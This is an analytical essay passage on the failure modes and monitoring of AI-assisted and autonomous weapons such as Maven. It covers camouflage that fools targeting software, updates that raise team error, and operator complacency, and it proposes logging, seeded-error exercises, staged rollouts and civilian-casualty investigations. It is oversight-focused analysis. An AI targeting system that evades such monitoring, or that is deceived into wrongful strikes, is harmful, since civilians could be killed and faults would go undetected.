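Soldiers' errors usually vary more, because one crew is tired, another is badly trained and a third has a dirty lens. An officer can replace a bad crew. But if all of a force's autonomous guns share a fault, it may have to switch them all off and go back to machine guns that its soldiers no longer practise with. Soldiers can also make the same mistake in many places if they had the same training or false intelligence. The old database entry for the school in Minab could have misled any planner who used it, with or without Maven.

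One advantage of shared software is that once engineers understand a fault, they can correct it in every gun with one update, while a bad habit soldiers learned in training has to be corrected crew by crew.

### Camouflage, updates and unfamiliar places

Enemies adapt to non-autonomous weapons too, but they may find it easier to deceive software that reacts the same way every time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it shows how far performance in war can fall below performance on a test range.

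Camouflage can also endanger civilians. In the earlier example with 10 military vehicles among 1,000, about half of the software's alarms were false. If camouflage reduces detection from 95% to 50%, the software raises about 5 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are false. Engineers could lower the threshold until the software again detects 95% of military vehicles. On the bell-curve assumption, the false alarm rate would then rise from 1% to about 25%, and the software would wrongly flag roughly 250 civilian vehicles.

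An update can make a team worse even if it makes the machine better. In the calculation of team error, Machine A erred in 10% of decisions and its team in 7.5%. Suppose an update cuts the machine's errors to 8%, mostly by removing those that are easy to spot, and the share of errors its operators catch falls from 70% to 60%. If the operators still wrongly override 5% of correct outputs, the team errs in 7.8% of decisions.

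After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. They could prevent another such attack, but they could also encourage staff to check less themselves, so tests of the functions would need to include the staff.

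Larger changes may come for reasons unrelated to performance. Hours before the bombing began, Trump announced that government agencies had six months to remove Anthropic's technology, after a dispute with the company over using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Replacing the model inside a targeting system changes which mistakes the system makes, and staff who have learned to recognise the old mistakes may not recognise the new ones.

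A force can also take an unchanged system somewhere new. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Bot Mutiny's summary, Maven's first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Military Times, citing Pentagon data, gives a later figure of roughly 60% for identifying objects, but we can't tell how much Maven improved without knowing the conditions of both tests.

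Using a system for a new task can cause the same problem as using it in a new place. If staff relied on Maven to detect outdated intelligence before anyone had tested whether it could, its accuracy at recognising vehicles was irrelevant to that use.

### What monitoring could detect

The number of attacks is the simplest thing to monitor. If the force records every attack, it can publish the total number of wrongful engagements it knows of alongside the rate, and check whether the total is rising even as the rate falls.

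The gun can also log every override, but a fall in overrides could mean either that the software has improved or that operators have stopped checking. Supervisors could find out which by inserting known errors during exercises and measuring the share that operators catch. By the sample-size formula used for trials, they would need about 90 such errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%.

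To address lost skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. A force could do the same by sending crews to the range with the old machine gun every few months, which would both measure their skill and preserve some of it. But small losses are hard to detect. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one with 80% probability would take about 820 examinations in each period, so a force would have to pool results from many crews.

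Engineers should rerun old tests after each update, because fixing one fault can bring back another. They should add recordings that the developers have not seen, then test the updated gun with its operators. The force could install the update on 10 of its 100 guns first, so that a new shared fault would affect only those 10. If several guns in different places suddenly raised the same kind of alarm, the force would have reason to stop all of them until someone found the cause.

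Enemy adaptation is harder to detect, because a vehicle that fools the gun may not appear in the log. An opposing team could repeat its tests every few months, using tricks seen in recent fighting. Investigators could also rerun the software on the recordings whenever they learn that an attacker got past the gun.

The log may not show wrongful engagements either, if the software classified the target as hostile and the operator believed it was. Finding them requires an investigation of who died, preferably one that includes witnesses and outside groups, and such investigations can be slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off an intelligence review tied to the Minab attack. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted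 that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, in a report that became public only in August 2026. A fault that caused one wrongful attack could cause many more before an investigation finds it, so a force needs to decide in advance which early signs are enough to suspend the gun's use.

Investigators also need to know which attacks involved the system, who checked the target and how long they had. *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars edition of Shabibi's article, reports that the number of American strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Even a complete list of the civilians killed there could not show whether strikes with Maven killed more or fewer civilians than strikes without it.
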